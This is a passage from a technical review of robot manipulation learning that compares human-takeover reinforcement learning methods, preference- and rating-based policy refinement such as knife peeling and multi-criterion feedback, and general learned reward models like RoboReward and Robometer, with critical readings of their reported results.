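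The program then compares the critic's values for the two actions at the moment of the takeover:

$$A_{\text{cf}}=\max\left(Q(s,a^{\text{policy}})-Q(s,a^{\text{human}}),0\right)$$

If the critic scores the policy's action 0.8 and the human action 0.3, the difference is 0.5. PACT subtracts up to this amount from the critic's training targets over the poor segment. The last step loses the full 0.5, a step halfway through loses 0.11 and the first loses 0.02, because early actions are less likely to have caused the takeover. A second loss term pulls the policy towards the human action and away from its own.

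OHP-RL and PACT respond in opposite ways when the critic rates the robot's action above the person's. With values of 0.8 for the robot's action and 0.3 for the person's, OHP-RL lowers its gate target to 0.38 and relies less on the person. PACT treats the person's action as correct and adjusts the critic. OHP-RL's approach is better when operators make poor corrections, and PACT's is better when the critic is inaccurate, as it often is early in training. No study has compared the two directly.

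The PACT researchers tested their method against HIL-SERL on a six-jointed arm, with 20 demonstrations per task.

| Task | HIL-SERL success | PACT success | HIL-SERL interventions | PACT interventions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Press a toaster lever | 85% | 95% | 43.6% | 19.1% |
| Insert a block | 73% | 90% | 45.3% | 32.5% |
| Pick up a toy banana | 67% | 95% | 35.8% | 26.1% |
| Put a toy aubergine on a plate | 55% | 70% | 54.9% | 36.6% |
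| Move a part between pegs | 10% | 62.5% | 56.0% | 47.2% |

The intervention rate is the share of robot steps under human control. Average success rose from 58.0% to 82.5%, and average training time fell from 81 to 63 minutes. Without the critic correction, success on the block task after 30 minutes fell from 90% to 60%.

They also checked the critic's estimates for the poor segments against the reward that actually followed. HIL-SERL overestimated the reward on all five tasks, while PACT underestimated it, and PACT's error was larger on four of them. Some underestimation is intended, since part of the reward came from the person's rescue, but nobody knows how much of it should be credited to the robot's own actions. PACT can also penalise good behaviour. If a robot puts a badly gripped block down to get a better hold, predicted progress may drop even though the decision was sensible.

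HIL-SERL's perfect results did not carry over to these other tasks and laboratories. It averaged 58% in the PACT study and reached 16% on the sandbag task in the OHP-RL study. The tasks and robots were different, and researchers may tune a rival's method less carefully than their own. *ReF-HIL* (2026), which builds the critic's training around actions close to those the person chose, also uses HIL-SERL as a baseline, on five tasks with a UR5e arm. The comparison would be fairer if an independent group ran all these methods on the same tasks.

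### How much an operator protects

An operator can stop an arm before it breaks something, a safeguard missing when a robot explores alone. Luo and colleagues' robot practised with memory cards, a solid-state drive and a motherboard, and the finished computer still booted. For tasks involving contact, the controller also reduced the risk by using springlike impedance control and limiting the arm's targets, so even random actions were reasonably safe. Chisari and colleagues did not try their two weakest methods on the physical arm because they considered the policies unsafe, even though a person would have been present.

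Operators also need time to react. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels 25 centimetres in the half second someone might take to grab the controls. Operators can do least during fast movements such as the Jenga whip, for which Luo and colleagues considered live corrections impractical.

Corrections that protect the robot may not teach it the task well. In one of the OHP-RL paper's tests with the sandbag, the operator moved the arm away from danger instead of towards the goal, as a worried person might. With these corrections, SiLRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30%, while OHP-RL's fell less, from 68% to 52%.

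Operators may take over less often because the policy has improved, but also because they are tired, have grown used to the robot's behavior or expect the new method to do well. The intervention rate counts steps under human control, so a long correction of a harmless detour raises it more than a brief correction that prevents a crash. Even a rate of zero would describe only the situations that came up during training.

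Successful takeovers also leave a gap in the data. If the operator always stops the arm before it hits the table, the critic has to estimate the consequences of a collision without any examples. A reward that counts only success penalizes a collision only if it makes the attempt fail. In the bell task, a small-scale example of the problem, a policy trained without the preference term rushed to make contact and often moved sideways close to the bell. Before such a robot works unattended, engineers would need to test it without corrections and record contact forces and near misses as well as completed tasks.

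## Refining manipulation policies with human quality judgements, 2024–2026

A robot can remove all the skin from a potato and waste half the potato. A reward that counts only completed tasks, like the one in HIL-SERL, would score that attempt as highly as a thin, even peel. Several teams have therefore gone back to asking people how good an attempt was. They ask later in training than Christiano and colleagues did in 2017, when Hopper started with random movements and had to learn everything from people's answers. In most of the newer work, the policy first learns the skill by imitating 50 to 200 demonstrations and is then refined using people's judgements.

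### Adjusting a policy that already works

Many of these base policies are diffusion policies. To choose its next movements, a diffusion policy starts with random numbers and removes the noise in steps, using the camera images as a guide, until a short sequence of actions remains. Chen, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *FDPP*, adjusted such policies with a reward learned from comparisons. An annotator compared pairs of single moments from the policy's own runs, such as two positions of the robot's tip. Each reward model trained on 1,024 pairs, using the Bradley–Terry formula. Reinforcement learning then changed the policy to maximise

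$$\mathbb E\left[r(S,A)\right]-\alpha\sum_{k}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_{\text{new}}^{(k)}\,\Vert\,p_{\text{base}}^{(k)}\right)$$

where r is the learned reward for taking actions A in situation S. The second term measures how far the new policy departs from the base policy at each noise-removal step k, and α sets the penalty for departing.

The policy needs this penalty because the learned reward covers only the new preference, not the original task. In one simulated task, the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, and the annotator wanted it to stay out of one corner of the workspace. The policy got much worse at placing the block when α was too small and hardly changed when α was too large. With a suitable α, every run avoided the corner, compared with none before. (The paper reports these figures as the share of runs that entered the corner, but its other results only make sense if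 they are the share that avoided it.) Success fell from 98% to 90%, and the average run grew from 58 steps to 120 because the robot had to take a detour.

In simulated block stacking, following the preferences also helped the robot complete the task. A preference for centred blocks reduced the final offset from 3.9 to 0.9 centimetres and raised success from 88% to 92%. A preference for aligned blocks reduced the final angle between blocks from 33 to 21 degrees and raised success from 88% to 96%. But a simulator can measure offsets and angles without human judgements. Annotators who compare single moments also cannot reward smooth or careful motion.

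Folding styles are harder to reduce to one measurement. *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* introduces a method called RKO and tests it on two physical arms that fold trousers, sleeves and T-shirts. The feedback consists of whole demonstrations, 60 of the wanted style and 60 of an unwanted one, so nobody compares the robot's attempts. The base policy has already learned a third style from 100 demonstrations. RKO, a variant of Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, minimises

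$$L=-\frac{\sum_b s_b\,\sigma(q_bA_b)}{\sum_b s_b}$$

Here q_b is 1 for a wanted demonstration and −1 for an unwanted one, and σ is the logistic function. A_b measures how much more closely the new policy reproduces the demonstration than the base policy does. The weight s_b is larger when a wanted and an unwanted demonstration have similar camera images, because the policy could most easily confuse the two styles in those cases.

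The researchers ran each policy ten times on each of nine combinations of garment and style, and scored each run from 0 to 1 for correct picks and places. On average, RKO scored 0.69 and plain imitation of the wanted demonstrations scored 0.56. Direct preference optimisation scored 0.55, so learning from unwanted demonstrations did not help with every method. Scores varied widely between runs, with standard deviations for RKO between 0.17 and 0.37. In a separate test using one style per garment, the researchers estimated the probability that RKO is better than plain imitation at 87% for trousers and 70% for sleeves. Most failures began with a badly angled gripper or a wrong first action, which put the arms in a state that no demonstration covered.

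### Peeling with a knife

In *How to Peel with a Knife*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) chose knife peeling because force matters throughout the task and no single measurement captures the quality of a peel. A vegetable peeler fixes the depth and angle of its blade, but a robot with a knife has to control both while following a curved surface.

The robot is a seven-jointed arm fitted with a knife, with two cameras beside it and a sensor that measures the forces and torques between the arm and the knife. The policy sends a new target ten times a second. An impedance controller follows that target 500 times a second and handles changes in contact that are too fast for the policy.

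An operator used a 3D mouse to demonstrate 50 peeling strokes on cucumbers, 150 on apples and 200 on potatoes. Guiding the arm by hand took 14 seconds per stroke, compared with 46 with the mouse, and the peels were nearly as good. But when the robot replayed the hand-guided movements, it failed in all ten trials, because the recordings did not capture how stiffly the person had guided the arm.

A diffusion policy learned to imitate the mouse-driven strokes from greyscale images, depth images and force readings. On potatoes, it succeeded in four of five trials with the force readings and three of five without them. This is only weak evidence that force sensing helps, although the average quality score also fell without the readings, from 5.9 to 5.2 out of 9. With colour images, the policy never succeeded. Lin and colleagues think greyscale makes the policy rely on shape instead of surface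 texture.

#### From an expert's scores to a reward

The paper calls its labels preferences, but they are ratings from a single expert, who did not compare one peel with another. The expert gave each stroke an overall score from 0 to 9, with 9 for a long, thin peel. The expert also divided the stroke into short segments, two per second, and put each into one of six thickness categories. Fixed tables convert these labels into numbers between 0 and 1, and for apples the reward at each step is

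$$r=0.85\,T+0.15\,H$$

where T comes from the thickness of the segment and H from the overall score. For potatoes, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If T is below 0.1, the reward is simply T, so a good overall score cannot make up for a segment that is far too thick.

Suppose an apple peel is long but rather thick overall, which gives H = 0.8. In that peel, a segment of ideal thickness (T = 1) gets 0.97, while a segment that is clearly too thick (T = 0.3) gets 0.38.

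The reward model is a small network that learns to predict r from the action and the base policy's encoding of the images and forces. It minimises the squared error and does not need the Bradley–Terry formula. Its scores also have a fixed zero, which comparisons alone cannot provide.

#### Correcting a frozen policy

Lin and colleagues then freeze the base policy, so that further training cannot damage its ability to keep the blade in contact. A second small network learns a residual, which is a correction added to each of the base policy's actions. It minimises

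$$L=\mathbb E\left[w\,\lVert a_{\text{res}}-(a_{\text{demo}}-a_{\text{base}})\rVert^2\right]+\lambda\,\mathbb E\left[\lVert a_{\text{res}}\rVert^2\right],\qquad w=\frac{e^{\beta r}}{\mathbb E\left[e^{\beta r}\right]}$$

The first term pulls the corrected action towards the operator's action, and the weight w makes highly rewarded steps count more. The second term keeps the corrections small.

Suppose the base policy would move the blade 1.0 millimetre inwards. In almost the same situation, one demonstration moved it 0.6 millimetres and received a reward of 1, while another moved it 1.4 millimetres and received 0. With equal weights, the two corrections of −0.4 and +0.4 cancel out. With β = 2, the better demonstration counts 7.4 times as much, and the best correction, ignoring the second term, is about −0.3 millimetres, so the blade moves 0.7 millimetres. All the corrections come from recorded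 strokes, so the robot does not try anything new during this stage.

#### Accurate rewards, failed peels

A trial counted as a success if the peel's overall score was above 3. The table shows results from five trials per food and method.

| Training | Apple success | Apple score | Potato success | Potato score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Base policy | 60% | 3.8 | 80% | 5.9 |
| Residual, both kinds of label | 100% | 7.1 | 100% | 7.3 |
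| Residual, thickness labels only | 40% | 3.8 | 60% | 4.0 |
| Residual, overall scores only | 0% | 1.4 | 60% | 4.4 |
| Both kinds of label, no residual | 0% | 1.2 | 40% | 3.0 |
| Both kinds of label, learned critic | 0% | 0.2 | 0% | 2.6 |

Refinement raised success from three trials out of five to all five on apples, and from four to five on potatoes. The 95% intervals overlap; for apples, they are 23–88% before refinement and 57–100% after. If refinement had no effect, both apple failures would fall among the base policy's trials by chance 22% of the time, and the single potato failure would do so half the time. The quality scores are better evidence, since the average for apples nearly doubled. However, Lin and colleagues do not report blinding the scorer to which policy made each peel.

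On held-out strokes, the reward model ranked over 90% of pairs in the same order as the expert's labels. The version with a learned critic used this reward model to estimate how much better each action was than the policy's usual behaviour, and weighted the imitation accordingly. It produced no acceptable peels in ten trials, so ranking recorded strokes accurately did not ensure that every way of using the reward would work.

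Training on the overall scores alone failed on all five apples. An overall score gives every step of a stroke the same label, so it cannot show which moment spoiled the peel. Apples also leave less room for error, which Lin and colleagues attribute to their slippery skin, strong curvature and narrow range of acceptable thickness.

The team tried ten alternatives that changed the labels, the weighting or the network. None had a higher success rate than the base policy on either food, and eight never succeeded on apples. The chosen version succeeded in all ten trials across the two foods, so its performance is unlikely to be due to luck. But so many failed alternatives suggest that a team applying the method to another task might have to tune it again.

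#### Other fruit and vegetables

The policies trained on cucumbers, apples and potatoes succeeded every time on new pieces of the same food. On foods absent from their training, the apple policy succeeded in nine of ten trials on pears, the potato policy in eight of ten on daikon radishes, and the cucumber policy in five of ten on zucchini. Of these three new foods, zucchini looks the most like the food its policy was trained on, but Lin and colleagues suspect that its firmer skin and softer flesh change the contact forces.

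The policies failed when the shape, firmness or texture differed too much from the demonstrations, as when the cucumber policy tried to peel an apple or the potato policy tried to peel a cucumber. The blade typically cut too deep or lost contact with the surface.

### Comparing attempts on one criterion at a time

In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collect a separate human judgement for each criterion, such as hygiene, speed or smoothness, so that people don't have to weigh the criteria against each other. For example, if one robot picks up a slice of toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, and another uses a spatula but drops the toast, a person asked only which attempt was better has to decide how much hygiene matters compared with keeping hold of the toast.

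The annotator watches two recordings side by side and, for each criterion, picks the better one or calls them equal. The program discards the ties, and the Bradley–Terry model then applies to each criterion separately.

Suppose recording A scores one point higher than recording B on speed and two points lower on hygiene. The model predicts that the annotator will choose A 73% of the time for speed and 12% of the time for hygiene. If annotators had to give one overall answer, they might split evenly, and the reward model would learn that the two attempts are equally good.

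The reward model is a pretrained vision-language model, a network that takes both images and text. It receives the criterion in words, so one network can score all the criteria. It can also learn that "fast" and "speed" mean nearly the same thing. For each sampled moment, it takes the images up to that point and outputs a score. The sum of these scores is the reward for the whole attempt.

#### A policy that takes scores as instructions

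The program then scores every recorded attempt on every chosen criterion and rescales the results, so that each criterion has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The policy starts from π0.5, a pretrained vision-language-action model, and learns by minimising

$$L=-\sum_t\ln\pi\left(a_t\mid s_t,\;l_1,r_1,\;\ldots,\;l_K,r_K\right)$$

where l₁ to l_K are the criteria and r₁ to r_K are the attempt's scores. The scores appear as text in the robot's instruction. A quick but jerky attempt might carry a speed of 1.2 and a smoothness of −0.8, and the policy learns to reproduce it under those numbers. During testing, the team enters high scores, and the policy produces the behaviour that it has associated with them. π∗0.6 does something similar with a single "positive" or "negative" label.

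The robot then makes new attempts, people compare them, and both models train again. For example, the labels for folding shorts first recorded whether the robot had made each fold, then shifted to wrinkles and alignment as it became more reliable.

Someone still has to choose the scores at test time, and a request far beyond anything in the recordings may not produce sensible behaviour. The policy also uses a fixed set of criteria, so adding one requires retraining.

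#### Four tasks on a Franka arm

Torne and colleagues tested the method on a physical Franka arm, with 20 runs for each method compared. The robot set a table with two plates, a cup and cutlery, moved toast from a tray to a plate, folded shorts three times, and put a cube into one of three bowls. The researchers fixed the criteria in advance for the table and cube tasks, while annotators wrote their own for the toast task. The paper gives conflicting accounts of how the criteria for the shorts task were set.

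The team compared the method with two versions whose labels recorded only which attempt in each pair was better overall. One used the same number of recorded pairs as the method, and the other used more to make up for having only one label per pair. Another baseline, filtered imitation, trained the robot to copy the demonstrations and its own successful attempts.

| Task | Named criteria | Overall, same pairs | Overall, more pairs | Filtered imitation |
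|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Set a table | 94% | 64% | 77% | 65% |
| Plate toast | 70% | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| Fold shorts | 55% | 25% | 30% | 25% |
| Place a cube | 81% | 43% | 19% | 29% |
| Average | 75% | 33% | 34% | 37% |

The paper's headline gain of 38 percentage points is the average for named criteria minus the average for filtered imitation. Against the best baseline on each task, named criteria lead by 17 points on the table, 40 on toast, 25 on shorts and 38 on the cube, an average of 30. Some of the percentages are impossible with 20 pass-or-fail runs. The cube results fit 21 runs, and the table results seem to include partial credit.

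The design of the cube task favours the new method, because a single overall score doesn't specify which of three bowls the person wants. A success rate near 33% is therefore unsurprising. Without that task, the lead over filtered imitation falls to 33 points. Of the other three results, the one for shorts is the least certain, since the difference between 11 successes and 6 could be due to chance.

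The toast task provides the best evidence for separate criteria. Annotators compared 295 pairs and gave about 1,477 labels, using 41 wordings that the researchers grouped into six topics. The version with more pairs received a similar number of labels, 1,492 overall comparisons, but succeeded in only two of 20 runs, so the number of labels cannot explain the difference.

Torne and colleagues report only simulation results for a baseline modelled on π∗0.6. Their real-robot tests therefore don't show how named criteria compare with a stronger method that learns from success and failure.

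#### What the simulations add

In a simulated task, the robot had to put bread and a can into the right boxes, in the right order and without dropping them. Training on comparisons by named criterion led to 84% success, and training on the same number of overall comparisons led to 79%. The difference is within the reported errors of 9 and 6 points over three training runs. Methods that learned only from demonstrations or success labels reached at most 9%, except for the π∗0.6-style baseline, which reached 17%. For this task, having human comparisons mattered much more than splitting them by criterion.

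Another simulation tested whether the policy could combine qualities that had not occurred together. The robot had to put a nut on the right-hand peg quickly, but all its fast demonstrations used the left-hand peg. The policy with separate scores for speed and peg finished in 253 steps on average, compared with 392 for the version with the same number of overall labels.

In Torne and colleagues' detailed results, the two versions with a single overall score reached the requested peg in 89% to 97% of runs in both directions, but took much longer than their method. This only partly supports their claim that no other method performs well when someone reverses the request and asks for the left-hand peg. The simulated policies received the scores as plain numbers from a fixed list of criteria, so these tests did not assess the use of language.

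### What the labels cost

Each label took about 1.85 times as long to collect with the overall question as with named criteria, because with named criteria the annotator watches the two videos once and then answers several questions about them. A pair with five criteria would still take about 2.7 times as long as a pair with one overall question, and its five answers would give less information about the range of possible behaviour than answers about five different pairs.

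If that ratio held for toast, the 1,477 labels took as long as about 800 overall comparisons. The version that received 1,492 overall comparisons would then have used nearly twice as much of people's time, yet it did far worse. For shorts, matching the number of labels would have taken so long that the team stopped at 1,336 overall comparisons, having already spent more time on them than on the named criteria.

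Peeling needed much denser labels. Strokes in the cucumber demonstrations averaged 46 seconds, so at two thickness labels per second, a stroke of that length would need about 92 labels plus an overall score. Lin and colleagues do not report the total labelling time, but they argue that the effort is manageable because the reward model can learn from a few labelled strokes. When they instead used one detailed reward per stroke, the refined policy succeeded in two of five trials on apples and none on potatoes.

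Both studies got poor results from overall judgements, but probably for different reasons. The peeling expert followed a written scale that already ranked, for instance, a medium-length thin peel above a long thick one. Those scores were weak mainly because they did not record when a fault occurred. The toast annotators had no such scale and had to decide for themselves how to weigh different kinds of fault.

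The labels on named criteria worked even though they also covered whole attempts and did not mark when a fault occurred. A criterion such as "quality of the first fold" may be enough of a hint about where to look. In one table-setting run, the reward for each item rose around the time the robot placed it, while the reward from overall comparisons jumped near the end, when nothing important had happened. However, this is a single illustrative run, and the two studies also trained their policies differently.

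Neither study shows how much people would disagree when judging the same attempt. Lin and colleagues leave annotator disagreement to future work, and their conversion tables would need to be changed for someone who preferred thicker peels.

### How much depends on the demonstrations

Peeling needed good demonstrations from the start, because refinement only reweighted them and could not have made up for poor ones. On potatoes, the base policy succeeded in 10% of trials with 40 demonstrated strokes, 60% with 100 and 80% with 200. The 200 strokes used about 33 potatoes.

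Torne and colleagues could start from weaker skills because their robot kept making new attempts. Imitating the 148 toast demonstrations gave only 15% success, but the final policy reached 70% after 128 robot attempts. For the cube, they used 400 attempts and no demonstrations. The recordings still had to contain some good examples of each quality, though not necessarily in the same attempt.

Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PrefPI*, tried to move a policy beyond its demonstrations. In each round, the robot makes a batch of attempts and the method selects the preferred ones. The policy then learns to act in two modes, one trained on the preferred attempts and one on all the successful attempts so far. When it generates an action, the program exaggerates the difference between them:

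$$v=v_{\text{all}}+w\,(v_{\text{preferred}}-v_{\text{all}})$$

Here v is the change the policy makes to a noisy action at each step. With w = 5, the value used in the main experiments, predictions of 0.2 for all attempts and 0.3 for preferred attempts combine to give 0.7. The result can therefore lie beyond anything in the preferred set, and the next round starts from that result.

On a physical arm that carried a cube to a plate, three rounds of 50 attempts raised the highest point of the cube's path from 10.7 to 19.8 centimetres. Three more rounds added only 0.6 centimetres. In a separate test, 150 attempts reduced the time for the task from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds. The success rate stayed above 90% in most rounds. These preferences concerned height and speed, which can be measured directly, and in the simulated tests a program ranked the attempts from such measurements. The results do not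 show that the method can refine a quality that is harder to measure, such as how well something is peeled.

Rho and colleagues also compared PrefPI with FDPP in simulation, giving each method 50 labelled attempts per round. FDPP did much worse at improving policies that began with about 50% success. Rho and colleagues suggest that 50 labels were too few to train an accurate reward model. Imitating the preferred attempts worked about as well as PrefPI for these policies, because the base policy already produced the desired behaviour about half the time. But on one task that required a wider detour, FDPP achieved a larger change and a higher success rate than PrefPI, whose success fell to about 30%.

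The base policy for that detour task made almost the same movement every time, with a spread of about 1%. To test whether this lack of variation was the problem, Rho and colleagues trained two policies on 100 synthetic demonstrations each, all of a simulated robot carrying a bowl at an average height of 15 centimetres. The heights ranged from 12.5 to 17.5 centimetres in one set and from 14 to 16 in the other. After refinement, the policy with the wider range lifted the bowl to about 24 centimetres with over 85% success. The policy with the narrower range reached only about 20 centimetres and succeeded about half the time. An operator who repeats nearly the same motion in every demonstration may therefore produce a policy that is harder to adjust later.

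## General reward models and machine-made labels, 2024–2026

Torne and colleagues had to collect a new set of human labels for each task. To avoid this, some researchers use a vision-language model instead of people to judge the robot's behavior. Others train a single reward model on many robots and tasks so that other teams can reuse it without collecting their own labels.

### Asking a vision-language model

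*RL-VLM-F* (2024) keeps the training loop from 2017 but gets its preference labels from a vision-language model, such as Gemini or GPT-4 Vision, instead of a person. Someone first describes the goal in words. As the robot practises, the program pairs up camera images from its attempts and asks the model which one is closer to the goal. The model first writes a free-form comparison, and a second prompt then extracts a label from that text. The researchers used the same prompt template in all their experiments.

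Human judgement therefore enters mainly through the description of the goal. The answers can only reflect what an image shows, and a photograph of a cup in someone's hand looks the same whether the robot let go smoothly or made the person pull.

*Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (2024) uses a vision-language model's preferences between single frames to learn from existing real-world data. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses ratings instead of comparisons, which its researchers say makes better use of the model's answers. Their tests include manipulation with a real robot.

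*GRAPE* (2024) scores a vision-language-action model's attempts on separate stages of a task, ranks the attempts using those scores and trains the model on the better ones. If a robot has to put a cup on a shelf, for example, an attempt that lifts the cup and then drops it can rank above one that never reaches the cup, whereas a success label would treat both as failures. Someone still has to decide what the stage scores should favour. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) lists GRAPE among methods that rely on human supervision or hand-written rewards.

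Lee and colleagues also used large models as judges, but only to prepare training data. Their labelling process needed several model calls per video and was too slow to run while a robot was learning, so they ran it once and trained a smaller reward model on the results.

### Making failures out of successes

A reward model has to recognise failure, but most public robot recordings are successful demonstrations. Lee and colleagues took demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of recordings from many laboratories, and gave each the top score of 5. To create lower-scoring examples, they paired the same videos with different instructions. GPT-5 mini described each video and planned instructions that the video would fulfil only partly or not at all, a second model wrote them out, and GPT-5 mini checked the scores. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows some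 progress towards putting the pepper on a shelf, but none towards cleaning the pot. The team also cut successful videos short to create unfinished attempts.

Only 16% of the 45,072 training examples came from RoboArena, a project in which people run robot policies on real arms and score how far each attempt gets.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model on just over a million examples from 21 kinds of robot and from videos of people, though different camera views and subtasks of the same recording can count as separate examples. A program generated comparisons from these recordings. It paired successes with failures at the same task, or attempts with different progress scores. It also paired videos of different tasks and marked the one that matched the instruction as better. In other comparisons, it played part of a successful video backwards, so that the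 robot seemed to undo its work, and marked the original as better.

Neither team asked people to compare videos for its training set, though people supplied the demonstrations and RoboArena's scores. For Robometer, researchers also looked at ten recordings from each source to find where the task ended, since operators often keep recording after it is done. Other labels came from software and were sometimes poor. In the SOAR source, a vision-language model had generated the tasks and assessed the results, and Liang and colleagues had to filter out 45% of the recordings.

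Real robot failures remain scarce even in Robometer's large collection. Datasets that mix successes and failures make up 13% of its examples, and 73% of the examples in those datasets are simulated.

### One score per attempt or one per frame

RoboReward scores a finished attempt in whole numbers from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). Lee and colleagues chose this scale after simulated tests on three tasks. Policies learned faster from a reward model that predicted progress than from one that predicted only success or failure, and five levels worked about as well as a continuous scale.

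Robometer is built on a vision-language model with four billion parameters and receives eight frames of a video at a time. For each frame, it predicts progress between 0 and 1 and the probability that the task is complete. Given a second video, it also predicts which of the two better fits the instruction. Training minimises the sum of three losses:

$$L=L_{\text{progress}}+L_{\text{success}}+L_{\text{preference}}$$

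In a successful demonstration, the progress target for frame t of T is t/T. Frame 4 of 8, for example, gets a target of 0.5, even if the robot hesitated for the first half of the recording. Failed attempts can't be labeled this way, because the robot may have come close to finishing and then dropped the object. Unless someone has scored a failed attempt, the program uses it only in comparisons.

The preference loss is the usual cross-entropy, but Robometer calculates a single number from both videos together, so that the network can compare them directly, rather than scoring each video separately and taking the difference, as the Bradley–Terry model would. The comparisons can therefore improve the progress scores only indirectly, by changing the network that all three outputs share.

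### Agreement with people

RoboReward's benchmark contains 2,831 examples. The task descriptions are new to the model, though it has already seen many of the robots. The larger RoboReward model, with eight billion parameters, differed from the reference score by 0.67 points on average. The average difference was 0.69 for GPT-5 mini and 0.91 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained for robotics. RoboReward's average error ranged from 0.10 on one pick-and-place dataset to 1.39 on a dataset of two-armed robots.

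One annotator checked each reference score with GPT-5 mini's reasoning displayed, and the team discarded every example the annotator rejected. This filtering removes wrong labels but may also remove ambiguous cases, and seeing the reasoning could have swayed the annotator.

The 1,000 RoboArena attempts in the benchmark are a better test of agreement with people, because human evaluators gave the original scores. Reward training cut RoboReward's average error from 0.85 to 0.77 on these attempts, and from 0.89 to 0.66 on the rest of the benchmark, where the failures are artificial.

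Lee and colleagues also trained the smaller version of RoboReward without artificial failures. Without them, its error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 on the full benchmark but fell slightly on RoboArena, from 0.81 to 0.80. Training on artificial failures clearly helps a model recognise other artificial failures, but this benchmark can't show whether it also helps with real failures on robots other than RoboArena's.

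Liang and colleagues tested reward models on unfamiliar robots more directly. They collected failed, mediocre and successful attempts in six new settings at three universities. The paper gives the number of attempts as 976 in one place and 571 in another. Three of the six embodiments, which included human hands, were absent from Robometer's training data. The team then checked whether each model's final scores ranked attempts at the same task correctly.

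Liang and colleagues also tested Robo-Dopamine, a progress model from *General Process Reward Modeling for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*. Its developers argue that earlier models misjudge fine manipulation because they use only one view and do not account for the steps of a task. Robo-Dopamine normally receives a picture of the goal, but Liang and colleagues left it out so that every model had the same information.

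The table gives Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Without ties, a τ of 0.64 means 82% of pairs are in the right order.

| Reward model | Kendall's τ |
|---|---:|
| Robo-Dopamine, without a goal image | 0.45 |
| RoboReward, larger version | 0.47 |
| RoboReward, smaller version | 0.50 |
| Robometer, trained on RoboReward's data | 0.55 |
| Robometer, progress training only | 0.31 |
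| Robometer, with comparisons but no failed attempts | 0.54 |
| Robometer, full version | 0.64 |

The last three rows are good evidence that comparisons help. Adding comparisons raised τ from 0.31 to 0.54 even without failed attempts, and including failed attempts raised it further. When the team used an ordinary Bradley–Terry loss instead of analysing both videos together, τ fell to 0.33.

Liang and colleagues also report the correlation between predicted progress and elapsed time in successful videos, which was 0.93 with progress training alone and 0.94 for the full version. A model that tracked only elapsed time would score 1, so this measure is of little use for recognising failure.

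The reference order in the ranking test comes from three broad quality labels, so the test measures whether a model can tell a failure from a success, but not whether it agrees with people about which of two successes is better. Performance also varies between datasets. On RoboFAC, a separate collection of robot failures and corrections, Robometer's τ was 0.44 before further training on examples from that collection and 0.80 after.

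### Policies trained on real robots

Both teams used the rewards to improve pretrained policies with DSRL, a method that learns which of a diffusion policy's random starting numbers lead to better results. Lee and colleagues used a WidowX arm, which had to move a toy monkey onto a towel or open a drawer. Liang and colleagues used a Franka arm and compared Robometer with the smaller version of RoboReward. Each figure in the table is a success rate over 20 test runs.

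| Robot and task | Before training | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | RoboReward | Robometer | Human success labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| WidowX, toy monkey | 5% | 10% | 50% | – | 75% |
| WidowX, drawer | 10% | 45% | 80% | – | 90% |
| Franka, one stage | 20% | – | 55% | 85% | – |
| Franka, two stages | 20% | – | 20% | 70% | – |

RoboReward clearly improved both WidowX policies without anyone labelling the attempts. Human labels still gave better results, although the gap on the monkey task (15 successes against 10, with 20 runs each) could be due to chance. The human labels also recorded only whether an attempt succeeded, while the models scored it from 1 to 5. Nobody compared Robometer with human labels.

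On the Franka, Robometer's lead over RoboReward is convincing for the two-stage task, with 14 successes against 4. Its lead on the one-stage task, 17 against 11, is less certain, because chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time. The comparison also puts RoboReward at a disadvantage. Its developers designed it to score finished attempts, but Liang and colleagues also used it to decide when an attempt had succeeded. It often gave full marks when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and rewarded the mistake. Training the one-stage policy with Robometer took at most 45 minutes, and people only had to reset the scene.

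Robometer also helped policies learn from recorded data. On an SO-101 arm, a robot missing from Robometer's training set, policies trained with its rewards on a mixture of good and poor demonstrations succeeded 2.4 times as often on average as those trained with the best alternative reward. These tests also used 20 runs.

In Lee and colleagues' simulations, more accurate reward models led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. This seems to conflict with the results for the simulated feeding and scratching robots, which learned bad behaviour from accurate rewards. DSRL may explain the difference because it steers a policy that already resembles human demonstrations, which leaves fewer ways to exploit errors in the reward than learning from scratch does.

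### What a progress score misses

The case for a shared reward model is that it needs fewer labels and, with Robometer, gives feedback throughout an attempt instead of only at the end. Torne and colleagues object that rewards based on progress ignore how the robot does the task, so they had people name criteria such as speed and care.

The objection largely holds for RoboReward, whose scoring rules count only the final state and ignore the time taken. A robot that swings a full cup past someone's face and then puts it in the right place would earn a 5.

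Robometer scores every frame, so it could in principle penalise rough handling. But its program pairs attempts at the same task only when their outcomes or progress scores differ. It would not pair two successful handovers, one gentle and one rough, so the comparisons would not train the model to score the gentle one higher.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot detect contact force or how firm a grasp is, and that they did not train it to recognise dangerous states. It can also lose track of earlier events. When it scores the end of a 40-second attempt, its eight frames are almost six seconds apart, so a brief collision may not appear in any of them.

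Care and progress overlap when carelessness makes the task fail. On the Franka, the policy trained with Robometer learned to avoid collisions that the original policy had made. In a test on 100 other recordings from a Franka, Robometer also detected failures such as drops, spills and stalled attempts better than RoboReward did. Its average F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.81, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward, though it scored only 0.58 on towel folding. All of these failures prevented the robot from completing the task, so setting a cup down too hard without breaking it would not count as one.

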